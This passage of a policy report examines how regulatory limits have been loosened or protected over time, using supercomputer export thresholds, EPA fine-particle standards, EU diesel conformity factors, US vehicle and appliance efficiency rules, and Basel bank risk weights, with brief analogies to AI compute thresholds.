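Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the executive. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, ten months before BIS adopted its rule on rented chips. The act, which does not seem to have become law, would let the government control remote access as an export and so give such a rule a firmer legal basis.

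Two other proposals would restrict sales. The SAFE CHIPS Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in December 2025, would make the Commerce Department refuse licences for 30 months for chips more powerful than those China could buy at the time. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would require the government to notify Congress of large chip sales to China and let Congress block them, much as it can block arms sales. There is no clear record that either has been enacted. In early December, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill.

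A limit written into law would protect against a sudden loosening like the one in January, but it could also delay tightening. If Congress had fixed the 2022 rule in statute, the A800 and H800 would have stayed exportable until it passed another law. Mast's approach avoids this problem because it adds a check only when the government wants to allow a sale, so BIS could still tighten the limits quickly. The FRONTIER Act's increase-only rule does the opposite, allowing a threshold to be loosened but not tightened. Under Mast's approach, however, Congress would have to act each time to stop a sale, and a president who wanted the sale could veto the attempt.

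## Export limits on supercomputers from the 1990s onward

In the defence act for fiscal 1998, Congress required notice before the government loosened export limits on computers. The president had to justify increases in the speed of computer that companies could sell to countries such as China without prior review, and wait before a new level took effect. The limits kept rising after the act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed several of these increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the licensing limit almost a thousandfold.

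### The limits since 1992

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, while tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia were in tier 3, where a sale needed a licence if the computer was faster than a set limit. The table shows that limit from 1996 onward. Its two earlier figures are the speeds at which the Commerce Department classed a computer as high-performance.

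The figures up to 2002 come from GAO and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. Later figures come from BIS notices. The limits were first set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and are now set in weighted teraflops (WT).

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
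| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |
| Before September 2016 | 8.0 WT |
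| September 2016 | 12.5 WT |
| Before March 2023 | 29 WT |
| March 2023 | 70 WT |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security raised its export limit for computers from 0.75 to 8.0 weighted teraflops (WT) in several steps, one of which it announced in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). The limit now appears to be 70 WT, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department uses the same figure in its control list.

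### How cheap processors defeated the first measure

A computer's MTOPS score depended mainly on the clock rate of its processors. The score left out how quickly the machine fetched data from memory and how its parts exchanged data. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that real systems' performance could differ from their scores by a factor of two.

A more serious problem was that the limit applied to each machine separately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) put the fastest mass-market processor of August 2000 at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Twenty computers of 3,500 MTOPS each would have totalled roughly 70,000 MTOPS, but none would have needed a licence under the 28,000 limit. In May 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee had reported that clusters of readily available parts already reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Raising the limit could not solve this,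 because a buyer could always add more machines.

Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Some calculations also run badly when split across many machines.

Experts had wanted a different measure since at least 1995, when a study for the Commerce and Defense departments described MTOPS as a poor benchmark for export controls. But Congress wrote the measure into the 1998 act, and Commerce later told GAO that replacing it would require a change in the law. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions. In 2006 BIS changed the measure, apparently without a new law, and applied the act's notice requirement to the new formula.

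### Adjusted peak performance

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula also counted operations on shorter numbers, which could overstate a cheap processor's scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

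An exporter calculates a computer's adjusted peak performance (APP) by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. A computer that performs 2 trillion operations per second would have an APP of 0.6 weighted teraflops (WT) with ordinary processors and 1.8 WT with vector processors, so only the vector machine would have needed a licence under the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT. Today's limit of 70 WT corresponds to about 233 trillion operations per second on ordinary processors. APP doesn't count operations on the shorter numbers that AI models mostly use, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled AI chips with a separate measure since 2022.

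Export controls based on Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure of computing speed, could not stop buyers from building clusters, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted this. It chose a threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. BIS wanted to focus on specialised machines that were harder to copy.

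Correcting the measure was sensible, but the new limit also loosened the control. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence.

### Notice, justification and a waiting period

Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to determine themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that this was particularly hard in China. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons site. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to illegal shipments to Russia and paid an $8.5 million fine.

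The defence act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997, added an earlier check. Exporters had to notify Commerce before they sold a tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but first had to send Congress a report that covered:

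- how far foreign countries could already supply computers between the old and new levels
- every militarily significant use of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

The new level took effect six months after the report. Congress shortened this wait to 60 days in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the wait had been 120 days, but 120 days was the separate wait for moving a country out of tier 3, which BIS still observed in 2006.

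At first, the wait delayed only the notification level. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licensing limit to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. In between, a company could sell China a computer of 20,000 MTOPS without a licence, but it had to notify the Commerce Department first.

GAO's Westin (2001) testified in *High Performance Computer Export Controls* that Commerce received 3,764 of those notifications between February 1998 and September 2000 and asked for a licence application in 204 cases. It approved 39 of these applications with conditions, denied 12 and returned 153 without approval, some because they were incomplete. In January 2001 Clinton set both levels at 85,000 MTOPS, so the separate notification check ended when the waiting period expired on 20 March.

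The wait does not seem to have stopped or changed any increase. The act did not require Congress to approve the president's report, so Congress could have blocked an increase only by passing another law. The wait did postpone some changes. The 70 WT limit, for example, took effect exactly 60 days after BIS sent Congress its report on the limit on 13 January 2023.

Sixty days was also too short for GAO to finish a review. It published its findings on the 2002 increase five months after that increase took effect, and those on the 2006 limit two months after. With a six-month wait, Congress would have had the 2006 findings in time, but the 2002 report would still have come about five weeks too late. More time alone might not have been enough, since GAO criticised the August 2000 increase two months before the notification level rose, and the increase went ahead unchanged.

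### GAO's objections

In 2000, GAO found that the president's August report mentioned only 22 military uses of computers. A 1998 study that the government had used for the report listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines above the previous civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS. The president's report did not explain how any particular use would affect national security. It also omitted that clusters had already passed the new limit, which would have shown that the control was ineffective.

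The limit rose to 85,000 MTOPS almost a year before the Defense Department expected other countries to reach that speed with clusters. Computers below the new limit could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the 1998 study, according to Westin.

GAO's review of the 190,000 MTOPS limit was the most damaging. A coalition of computer companies asked for an increase in August 2001. The president's report in December predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which would score close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002. It named ten manufacturers, five of them foreign. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only one, the American company Unisys, was making such a server. Unisys's director of government affairs was also a co-chair of the coalition that requested the increase.

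Commerce had a formal procedure for testing claims like this, called a foreign availability assessment. It determines whether buyers can get comparable products from outside the United States in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not done one because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said that the department lacked the resources.

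### The government's reply

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms in 2002 but replied that high-performance computers "can no longer be controlled effectively". It argued that clusters could do most of the same work, and that most weapons design could run on uncontrolled computers with only a slight delay. American nuclear laboratories were moving from single large machines to networks and clusters. The Commerce Department added that a majority of countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, wanted to stop controlling computer hardware altogether.

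Foreign availability is a good reason to loosen a limit. If a Chinese laboratory can buy an equally good machine from Japan, an American licence requirement makes American companies lose sales and protects nobody. But this argument depends on what buyers can get, and the president's report was wrong about that in 2002. The Defense Department was also divided over clusters. One of its studies found in October 2001 that clusters did not match the overall performance of American manufacturers' stand-alone systems.

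Evidence of availability addresses only the first of the three questions in the act. In 2006 the Defense Department told GAO that a complete analysis of military uses was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so fast. That is a fair objection to covering hundreds of applications, but the department could still have analysed the few most dangerous ones. Its officials told GAO that a strategic assessment of selected applications would be more useful to Congress. The president's report included neither a complete analysis nor a selective assessment.

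### Corrections and erosion

The increases of the 1990s look mostly like corrections, at least in the sense that the limit needed to rise. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1994 limit would have covered ordinary office machines. The evidence for how far to raise the limit was weaker. GAO found significant limitations in the Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase, and nobody had assessed how sales to particular countries would affect national security.

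The increase to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 was also reasonable, despite the poor accompanying report. The government expected computers with eight ordinary processors to reach 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, and clusters had already reached much higher speeds. The next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was premature because it exceeded what clusters had achieved.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is the clearest case of erosion. The government gave up a control on machines that foreign companies were not yet selling, and it relied on a forecast from the industry that wanted the change. Some manufacturers did plan to introduce such servers in 2003 or later, so the government may have been only a year or two early. But waiting would have put little burden on exporters, since in 2001 Commerce received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them.

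The United States also acted alone in 2002, when it stopped requiring licences to export computers below 190,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries while the Wassenaar limit stayed at 28,000 MTOPS. Commerce said that its control level still matched the Wassenaar one and that it had only widened an exception. GAO pointed out that this had the same practical effect as raising the control level.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since raised the limit in line with Wassenaar agreements. This adds an outside check, although the member countries also want to sell computers. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains the latest increase, from 29 to 70 WT. Banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more servers with 32 processor sockets, which were approaching the old limit and would probably pass it with newer chips. BIS expected no change in the number of licence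 applications, which suggests that the increase mainly kept ordinary servers from coming under the control. This looks like a correction, but BIS's explanation does not discuss military uses. It also says that 70 WT leaves room for "a few years' growth", so the new limit was higher than existing machines required.

Most of the increases before 2002 may have been justified individually, but nobody assessed their cumulative effect. An Energy Department report in 2001 concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. By the following year, China could buy machines up to 19 times as fast without a licence. The defence act for fiscal 2000 required a yearly assessment of the cumulative effect of licensed technology transfers to countries of concern, but GAO found in August 2002 that the Defense Department had not completed one. The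 assessment would also not have had to cover computers that no longer needed a licence.

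## Emission limits: scheduled reviews, test rules and bans on weakening

The supercomputer rules required the president to send Congress evidence only when raising a limit. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, whether or not anyone wants a change. Other emission laws have controlled revision through the details of a test, a single review halfway through a programme, or a ban on weaker standards.

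### The five-year review of air quality standards

EPA sets national standards for six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and particulate matter. A primary standard is a concentration in outdoor air that EPA judges "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards, explains the steps of a review:

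1. EPA compiles the research on the pollutant's effects in a science assessment.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, recommends whether to change the standard, about a year before EPA's deadline.
3. The head of EPA, called the administrator, proposes a decision, invites public comments and publishes a final rule.
4. If the rule differs from the committee's advice in any important respect, the administrator has to explain why.

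The EPA administrator may also revise a standard early. If the agency does nothing, the old standard stays in force, but citizens can sue to force an overdue review.

A new standard limits factories' emissions only indirectly. EPA decides which areas exceed the standard, and states then write plans to clean up those areas. For fine particles, an area in the "moderate" category has until the end of the sixth calendar year after EPA's decision to meet the standard. EPA can therefore postpone most of a standard's effect by delaying that decision.

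### Why EPA may not consider costs

In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, that the Clean Air Act "unambiguously bars" EPA from considering costs when it sets these standards. The Environmental Law Institute (2001) welcomed the ruling as confirming thirty years of interpretation. States can still consider costs when they choose how to comply. The D.C. Circuit also bars EPA from considering whether every area can meet a standard, because Congress expected some areas to fail and chose to allow leniency in enforcement rather than set a weaker national standard.

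Because administrators may not consider costs, one who wants a looser limit must argue that the air would still be safe. Outsiders can check that argument against published research. But particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so health evidence alone can't determine the limit. The administrator must decide how much risk is acceptable and can't openly say that cost influenced the decision. A commentary in Resources asked how disproportionate a burden Americans were willing to bear for a standard set this way.

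EPA estimates the costs of a standard, but it can't base the standard on them. When it lowered the fine-particle limit in 2012, it expected health benefits of $4.0 billion to $9.1 billion and costs of $53 million to $353 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality*. Even the lowest benefit estimate was about eleven times the highest cost estimate, although some companies and members of Congress expected higher costs.

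### The fine-particle limit from 15 to 9

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across. They come from vehicles, industry and fires, and researchers have linked them to heart attacks and asthma. The table shows the annual limit in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Year of decision | Limit | How the decision came about |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | A court ordered an overdue review |
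| 2006 | 15 (kept) | EPA rejected its advisers' recommendation |
| 2012 | 12 | States and campaign groups sued over a missed deadline |
| 2020 | 12 (kept) | EPA completed a review, with its advisers divided |
| 2024 | 9 | EPA revised the limit early |

EPA has often missed its deadlines. In 1994 a federal court in Arizona noted that almost 12 years had passed since the agency last reviewed the science on particles. The court gave EPA until 31 January 1997 to complete a new review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1995). That review produced the first limit for PM2.5.

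In 2006 EPA kept the limit at 15 against its science advisers' recommendation, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 but set no deadline, and EPA then did not finish its next five-year review on time. The Congressional Research Service reports that two campaign groups and a coalition of 11 states sued in February 2012, that EPA agreed in a court settlement to finish the review by 14 December, and that the administrator signed the cut to 12 that day.

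The 2020 and 2024 decisions show how much the limit depends on how the administrator reads the evidence. In 2020 the administrator focused on the average of the mean concentrations in the main US studies, which was 13.5, and kept the limit at 12 because it was already below that average. In 2024 a different administrator looked at the lowest mean in the key studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it.

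Suppose five studies find harm in places with mean concentrations of 9.3, 12, 14, 15 and 17.2. These concentrations average 13.5, so the 2020 method would support keeping a limit of 12, while the 2024 method, which looks to the lowest value, would support 9. Averaging can mask a good study that finds harm in fairly clean air. Using the lowest value takes account of that study but can make the limit depend on one result.

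The evidence had also changed by 2024. The study with a mean of 9.3 was new, and other new studies dealt better with alternative explanations for the harm. The committee, divided in 2020, now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. Most of the members were new, which might explain the shift, but one of the two returning members had favoured 12 in 2020 and now considered it inadequate. This suggests the cut was at least partly a response to better evidence.

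### The effort to restore 12

States and industry groups challenged the new limit in court, and EPA defended it until President Trump took office again in 2025. EPA then said it would replace the limit through a new rulemaking, but in November 2025 it instead asked the judges to strike the limit down. Vargas (2026) points out in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that a victory would have let EPA skip the normal process of proposing a change and inviting comments. The limit would have returned to 12 without new scientific advice.

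On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument by EPA and the challengers that every revision needs the "thorough review" that the law requires every five years. EPA had written only a supplement to its 2019 science assessment for the 2024 limit. The judges held that an early revision needs a scientific basis and a reasoned explanation but not a full review, because requiring one would stop EPA from responding promptly to new research.

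The ruling protected the limit of 9 but may also make it easier to weaken. The law firm Bracewell (2026) noted that the current EPA, too, can now reopen standards early without a full review. To raise the limit, the agency would have to explain why newer evidence, or a different reading of the old evidence, supports the change.

On 28 August, the industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Chemnick (2026) reported in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*. The states also petitioned, arguing in the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that scientific uncertainty and costs both rise as a limit falls, and that quick revisions give changing political views too much weight. They cite EPA's finding that 44% of fine particles come from wildland fires, which factory rules can't prevent.

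The states have a point about politics, since EPA announced its reconsideration of the 2020 decision within months of a change of president. But a full review before every change could delay protection for years after strong evidence appears. The Supreme Court does not seem to have acted on the petitions by early December.

The limit of 9 is therefore still the law, but it has had little effect so far. EPA missed its early 2026 deadline for naming the areas that exceed it. Campaign groups sued in April, and a court ordered EPA to name the areas by 6 February 2027, according to the American Lung Association (2026). Until EPA names them, states don't have to write clean-up plans for those areas.

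### Replacing the advisers

The Clean Air Act sets the science committee's timetable but has not stopped administrations from replacing its members. The first Trump administration replaced them and disbanded a separate panel on particles. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, then brought the dismissed scientists together to write independent recommendations. The Biden administration dismissed the committee in 2021 and named seven members, including two returning Trump appointees (The Hill, *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*). In January 2025 the second Trump administration removed all the members, calling it a "reset" (Michigan Public, 2025).

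The committee's seats stayed empty for more than a year. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) lists seven new members, including employees of the steelmaker Nucor and the carbon manufacturer Orion. EPA promised rigorous, independent advice and said that two members from state agencies would give those regulators a stronger voice. Reilly and Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that the committee has no academic researchers, who usually hold most of the seats. The new committee held its first public meeting on 22 July.

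An administrator who disagrees with the committee has to explain why, but may avoid this by appointing a more sympathetic committee. This may not work for long. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) suggests that repeated replacements could lead judges to give the committee's advice less weight. Advice from a well-chosen committee would then carry less weight too.

### When nobody sues

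By April 2026 EPA was late with its reviews of ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide. It had last completed a carbon monoxide review in 2011. According to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), nobody had sued to force these reviews, because environmental groups feared that the current EPA would reach conclusions they opposed.

The five-year deadline can thus fail when critics distrust the agency. They don't sue to enforce it because they prefer the old limit to a new review, and companies that are content with the limit have no reason to sue either. Keeping the old limit protects against a hasty loosening, but the agency may not consider new evidence that would justify a stricter limit for years.

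### Loosening a car limit through its test

In 2007 the European Parliament and the Council limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under the Euro 6 standard. Cars had to meet the limit only in a laboratory test, and many emitted several times as much on the road. The EU therefore added a road test, in which portable equipment measures the exhaust during normal driving.

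The European Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor" for this test. The first factor was 2.1, so a car could pass with 80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km. Part of the allowance was temporary and gave carmakers time to redesign their engines. The rest was a margin for errors in the portable equipment. In February 2016 a motion in Parliament to block the factors failed by 323 votes to 317.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The judges reasoned that the limit of 80 mg/km was an essential part of the law, which only Parliament and the Council could change. A car that emits 150 mg/km doesn't meet that limit, even if the Commission applies a multiplier. The court left the road test in place and let the multipliers stay in force for up to 12 months while the EU replaced them.

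The factor more than doubled the emissions permitted under the limit that legislators had adopted. The Commission could fairly reply that it still tightened the rules in practice, because cars previously had no binding limit on the road. But if carmakers needed a temporary limit of 168, the Commission could have proposed changing the law, and Parliament and the Council would have had to vote for that number openly.

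Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the EU's Court of Justice set aside the ruling because the cities had no right to bring the case. The factors did not directly change the cities' legal position, since the cities could still restrict traffic. A national government could have sued without showing a direct effect, but governments had helped to approve the factors. The court did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. That question could also matter if the Commission interpreted its power to amend the AI Act's compute threshold too broadly.

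The Commission later reduced the factor under rules that required a yearly review of the error margin as equipment improved.

| Applied to new types of car from | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The original plan set a factor of 1.5 for 2020, but better equipment had already led to a stricter test by then. The factor of 1.1 began to apply to all new cars in September 2024. The next standard, Euro 7, keeps the limit at 80 mg/km and was due to apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026.

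The yearly review worked better than the first factor because engineers could measure the error of portable equipment, while no measurement could show how much time carmakers deserved. If the error is 10%, a margin of 43% is hard to defend.

### Reopening US vehicle standards

EPA's 2012 greenhouse-gas standards covered cars and light trucks through model year 2025, when the agency expected new vehicles to emit an average of 163 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. Because nobody could predict technology and fuel prices that far ahead, EPA promised to decide by April 2018 whether the standards for 2022 to 2025 were still appropriate.

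The review had a deadline and included a technical report and public comments. The 2016 report found that carmakers could meet the standards at similar or lower cost than EPA had expected in 2012. EPA confirmed the standards in January 2017, more than a year before the deadline and about a week before President Obama left office. The Trump administration reopened the decision, and in April 2018 EPA concluded that the standards were too strict, citing lower fuel prices and weak demand for electric cars.

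Several states challenged that conclusion, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2019 because EPA had not yet changed any standard. In 2020, EPA and the transport department slowed the yearly tightening from about 5% to 1.5%. Over five years, the new rate would cut emissions per mile by about 7% (1 − 0.985^5), compared with 23% (1 − 0.95^5) at the earlier rate.

The Biden administration reversed that policy. EPA set a target of 161 grams per mile for 2026 in December 2021, and in 2024 it adopted standards that would reach 85 grams by 2032. In February 2026 the second Trump administration repealed all greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. It also withdrew the 2009 EPA finding that the standards depended on, which held that these gases endanger the public. The administration argued that the Clean Air Act does not allow EPA to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change.

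EPA justified its 2018 decision by claiming that the facts had changed. Under its 2026 argument, even strong evidence that a standard was cheap and effective could not justify keeping it. Health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, which had apparently not ruled by early December.

A mid-term review makes sense for a standard that runs more than a decade ahead. This one did not settle the standard because a new administration could repeat the review and reach the opposite conclusion. Carmakers plan new models several years in advance, so frequent reversals are costly for them too. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to follow a compromise stricter than the federal plan, partly to have a predictable target.

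In July 2025, Congress weakened the related fuel-economy rules without changing their targets. It reduced the civil penalty for carmakers that miss the targets to zero.

### A ban on weaker appliance standards

US law prevents the Energy Department from reversing its standards for household appliances in this way. Since 1987, an anti-backsliding rule has barred the department from amending a standard to let a product use more energy or to lower the minimum efficiency, so only Congress can weaken a standard.

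The main test involved central air conditioners. Their efficiency rating, called SEER, is the cooling a unit provides over a season divided by the electricity it uses. In January 2001, in President Clinton's last days in office, the department published a rule raising the minimum from 10 to 13 and requiring manufacturers to comply from 2006. The Bush administration delayed the rule and then replaced it with a minimum of 12.

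For the same cooling, a unit rated 13 uses 23% less electricity than one rated 10 (1 − 10/13), and a unit rated 12 uses 17% less. The department argued that it was free to choose 12 because the stricter rule had not yet taken effect.

In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York disagreed. It ruled that the ban on weaker standards applies as soon as the department publishes a final standard, even if manufacturers don't have to comply for years. Otherwise each new administration could cancel its predecessor's most recent standards before they had any effect. The minimum of 13 applied from 2006.

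Later attempts to avoid the ban kept the number but changed what it covered. Showerheads, for example, may release at most 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In 2020 the department decided to treat each nozzle as a separate showerhead, so a fitting with three nozzles could release 7.5 gallons a minute. The Biden administration restored the older definition in 2021, and President Trump ordered the department to rescind it in April 2025.

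In 2020 the department also created a new class for dishwashers with a normal cycle of an hour or less, and set no efficiency standard for it. The law allows separate classes for products with useful special features, but the ban on weakening standards protects very little if the department can put ordinary products into a new class with no standard. The Biden administration withdrew the class in 2022, but a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2024 that it had not properly justified the withdrawal.

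The second Trump administration challenged the standards more directly in May 2025, when the department proposed to withdraw or weaken them for many products, including dehumidifiers and air cleaners. It is unclear how many of these changes it had completed by December 2026, or whether they would survive in court. Also in May 2025, Congress cancelled recent standards for tankless gas water heaters and commercial refrigerators under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn new rules by a simple majority. The act forbids an agency to reissue a rule in substantially the same form unless a later law permits it, so the stricter standards for those products will be difficult to restore.

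The ban still appears to be in force. Critics object that it locks in mistakes. Suppose the department requires a more efficient dryer because it expects the extra parts to cost $50, but they cost $300. The department can't lower the standard, even if most buyers will never recover the cost through lower bills. It could, however, raise a standard itself if it had set it too low.

A permanent ban may also make officials more cautious at the start, since they can't undo a standard that proves too strict. The law reduces this risk by requiring the department to show that a standard is technically feasible and economically justified before adopting it. Manufacturers also benefit, because a company that invests in an efficient model knows the department can't later let rivals sell a cheaper, less efficient one.

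The objection is stronger where the evidence is poor. Engineers can measure an air conditioner's electricity use and estimate what a better compressor costs, so large mistakes should be rare. A regulator that sets a precautionary limit before it understands the danger is much more likely to need to loosen it. The law could let the department correct a proven error, provided it published the evidence, obtained an independent review and waited before the weaker standard took effect.

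## Bank capital ratios: risk weights, floors and rollbacks

In 1988 the first international agreement on bank capital required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The minimum is still 8%, but the amount of money it requires has changed several times because regulators have revised what counts as capital, how banks weight their assets by risk, and which banks face stricter rules.

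### How the requirement can fall while the ratio stays put

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, mostly its shareholders' money. Loan defaults reduce this capital, and the bank becomes insolvent once it runs out. The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies the value of each loan or security by a percentage that represents its risk, then adds up the results.

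A bank with 1,000 of assets and an average risk weight of 50% has risk-weighted assets of 500, so an 8% minimum ratio requires it to hold 40 of capital. If its supervisor then lets it use its own model, and the model produces an average weight of 35%, its risk-weighted assets fall to 350 and it needs only 28. The bank can then meet the same 8% minimum on the same loans with 30% less capital to absorb losses. If it keeps all 40, its reported ratio rises to 11.4%, which makes it look safer even though its loans and capital haven't changed.

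Regulators can also lower the risk weights. In March 2026 the US banking agencies proposed cutting the standard weight for corporate loans from 100% to 95%, and the weight for assets without a specific category from 100% to 90%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). At an 8% ratio, a bank would need $76 of capital for every $1,000 of corporate loans, instead of $80.

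### From fixed weights to banks' own models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, wrote the 1988 accord. The committee has no legal power, so each country has to put the standards into its own law. The accord used a few fixed risk weights, such as 0% for loans to the governments of most rich countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A loan to a sound multinational therefore needed as much capital as a loan of the same size to a struggling restaurant, which gave banks a reason to sell their safest corporate loans and keep the risky ones.

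The committee let banks use their own models to estimate trading losses in 1996, and extended this to loans in 2004 under the second accord, Basel II. A bank with its supervisor's approval estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. This corrected a fault in the fixed weights, but the bank holds the data and gains from a low estimate. An AI company is in a similar position when it tests its own model against its own threshold.

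Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, won approval in June 2007 to use its own models to calculate risk weights. The risk weight on its home loans fell from 50% to about 15%, which would cut the capital needed for £1,000 of mortgages from £40 to £12. In July it raised its interim dividend by 30%, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The bank failed because it could not renew its short-term funding, so a higher risk weight might not have saved it. But the approval allowed it to pay out money to shareholders just before it ran into trouble.

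*The Manipulation of Basel Risk Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) tested whether lower weights reflected lower risk. Across 115 banks in 21 countries, average weights fell after supervisors approved the models, and they fell most at banks with little capital, which had the most to gain. This suggests that some banks used the models to understate their risk, but a bank may also have adopted a model because its loans were safer than the standard weights implied.

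Behn, Haselmann and Vig tracked the outcomes of individual German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Loans under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than comparable loans under the old approach, yet more of them defaulted. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the banks knew of the extra risk. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared several American banks' risk estimates for loans they shared. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates.

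The average distortion may still be moderate. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a 10% capital ratio, the differences in risk weights could move the ratio by up to two percentage points either way, but 22 of the banks were within one point of the benchmark. But the exercise measured disagreement among banks, so it could not detect an error they all shared.

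### Higher requirements and two backstops after 2008

After the financial crisis, the committee agreed on Basel III in 2010. It raised the minimum for common equity, the capital that absorbs losses best, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, and added a 2.5% buffer that banks can use in bad times if they limit dividends. For the bank with risk-weighted assets of 500, that meant 35 of common equity instead of 10. The largest international banks also had to meet a surcharge. The overall minimum of 8% did not change.

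Basel III also introduced a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights. The minimum is 3%, so the bank with 1,000 of assets needs at least 30, whatever its model shows. This backstop is hard to manipulate, but when it is the binding requirement, a government bond needs as much capital as a risky loan of the same size, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the loan.

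The second backstop is the output floor, which the committee agreed on in 2017. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure that the standard weights would give. In the example, if the standard weights average 50%, they give risk-weighted assets of 500. The floor is 72.5% of that, or 362.5, and the capital requirement is 8% of the floor, or 29. The table compares the requirements, ignoring buffers and treating all capital as one kind.

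| How the requirement treats 1,000 of assets | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights averaging 50% | 500 | 40 |
| Bank's model, averaging 35% | 350 | 28 |
| The same model with the output floor | 362.5 | 29 |
| A more generous model, averaging 20%, with the floor | 362.5 | 29 |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | Not used | 30 |

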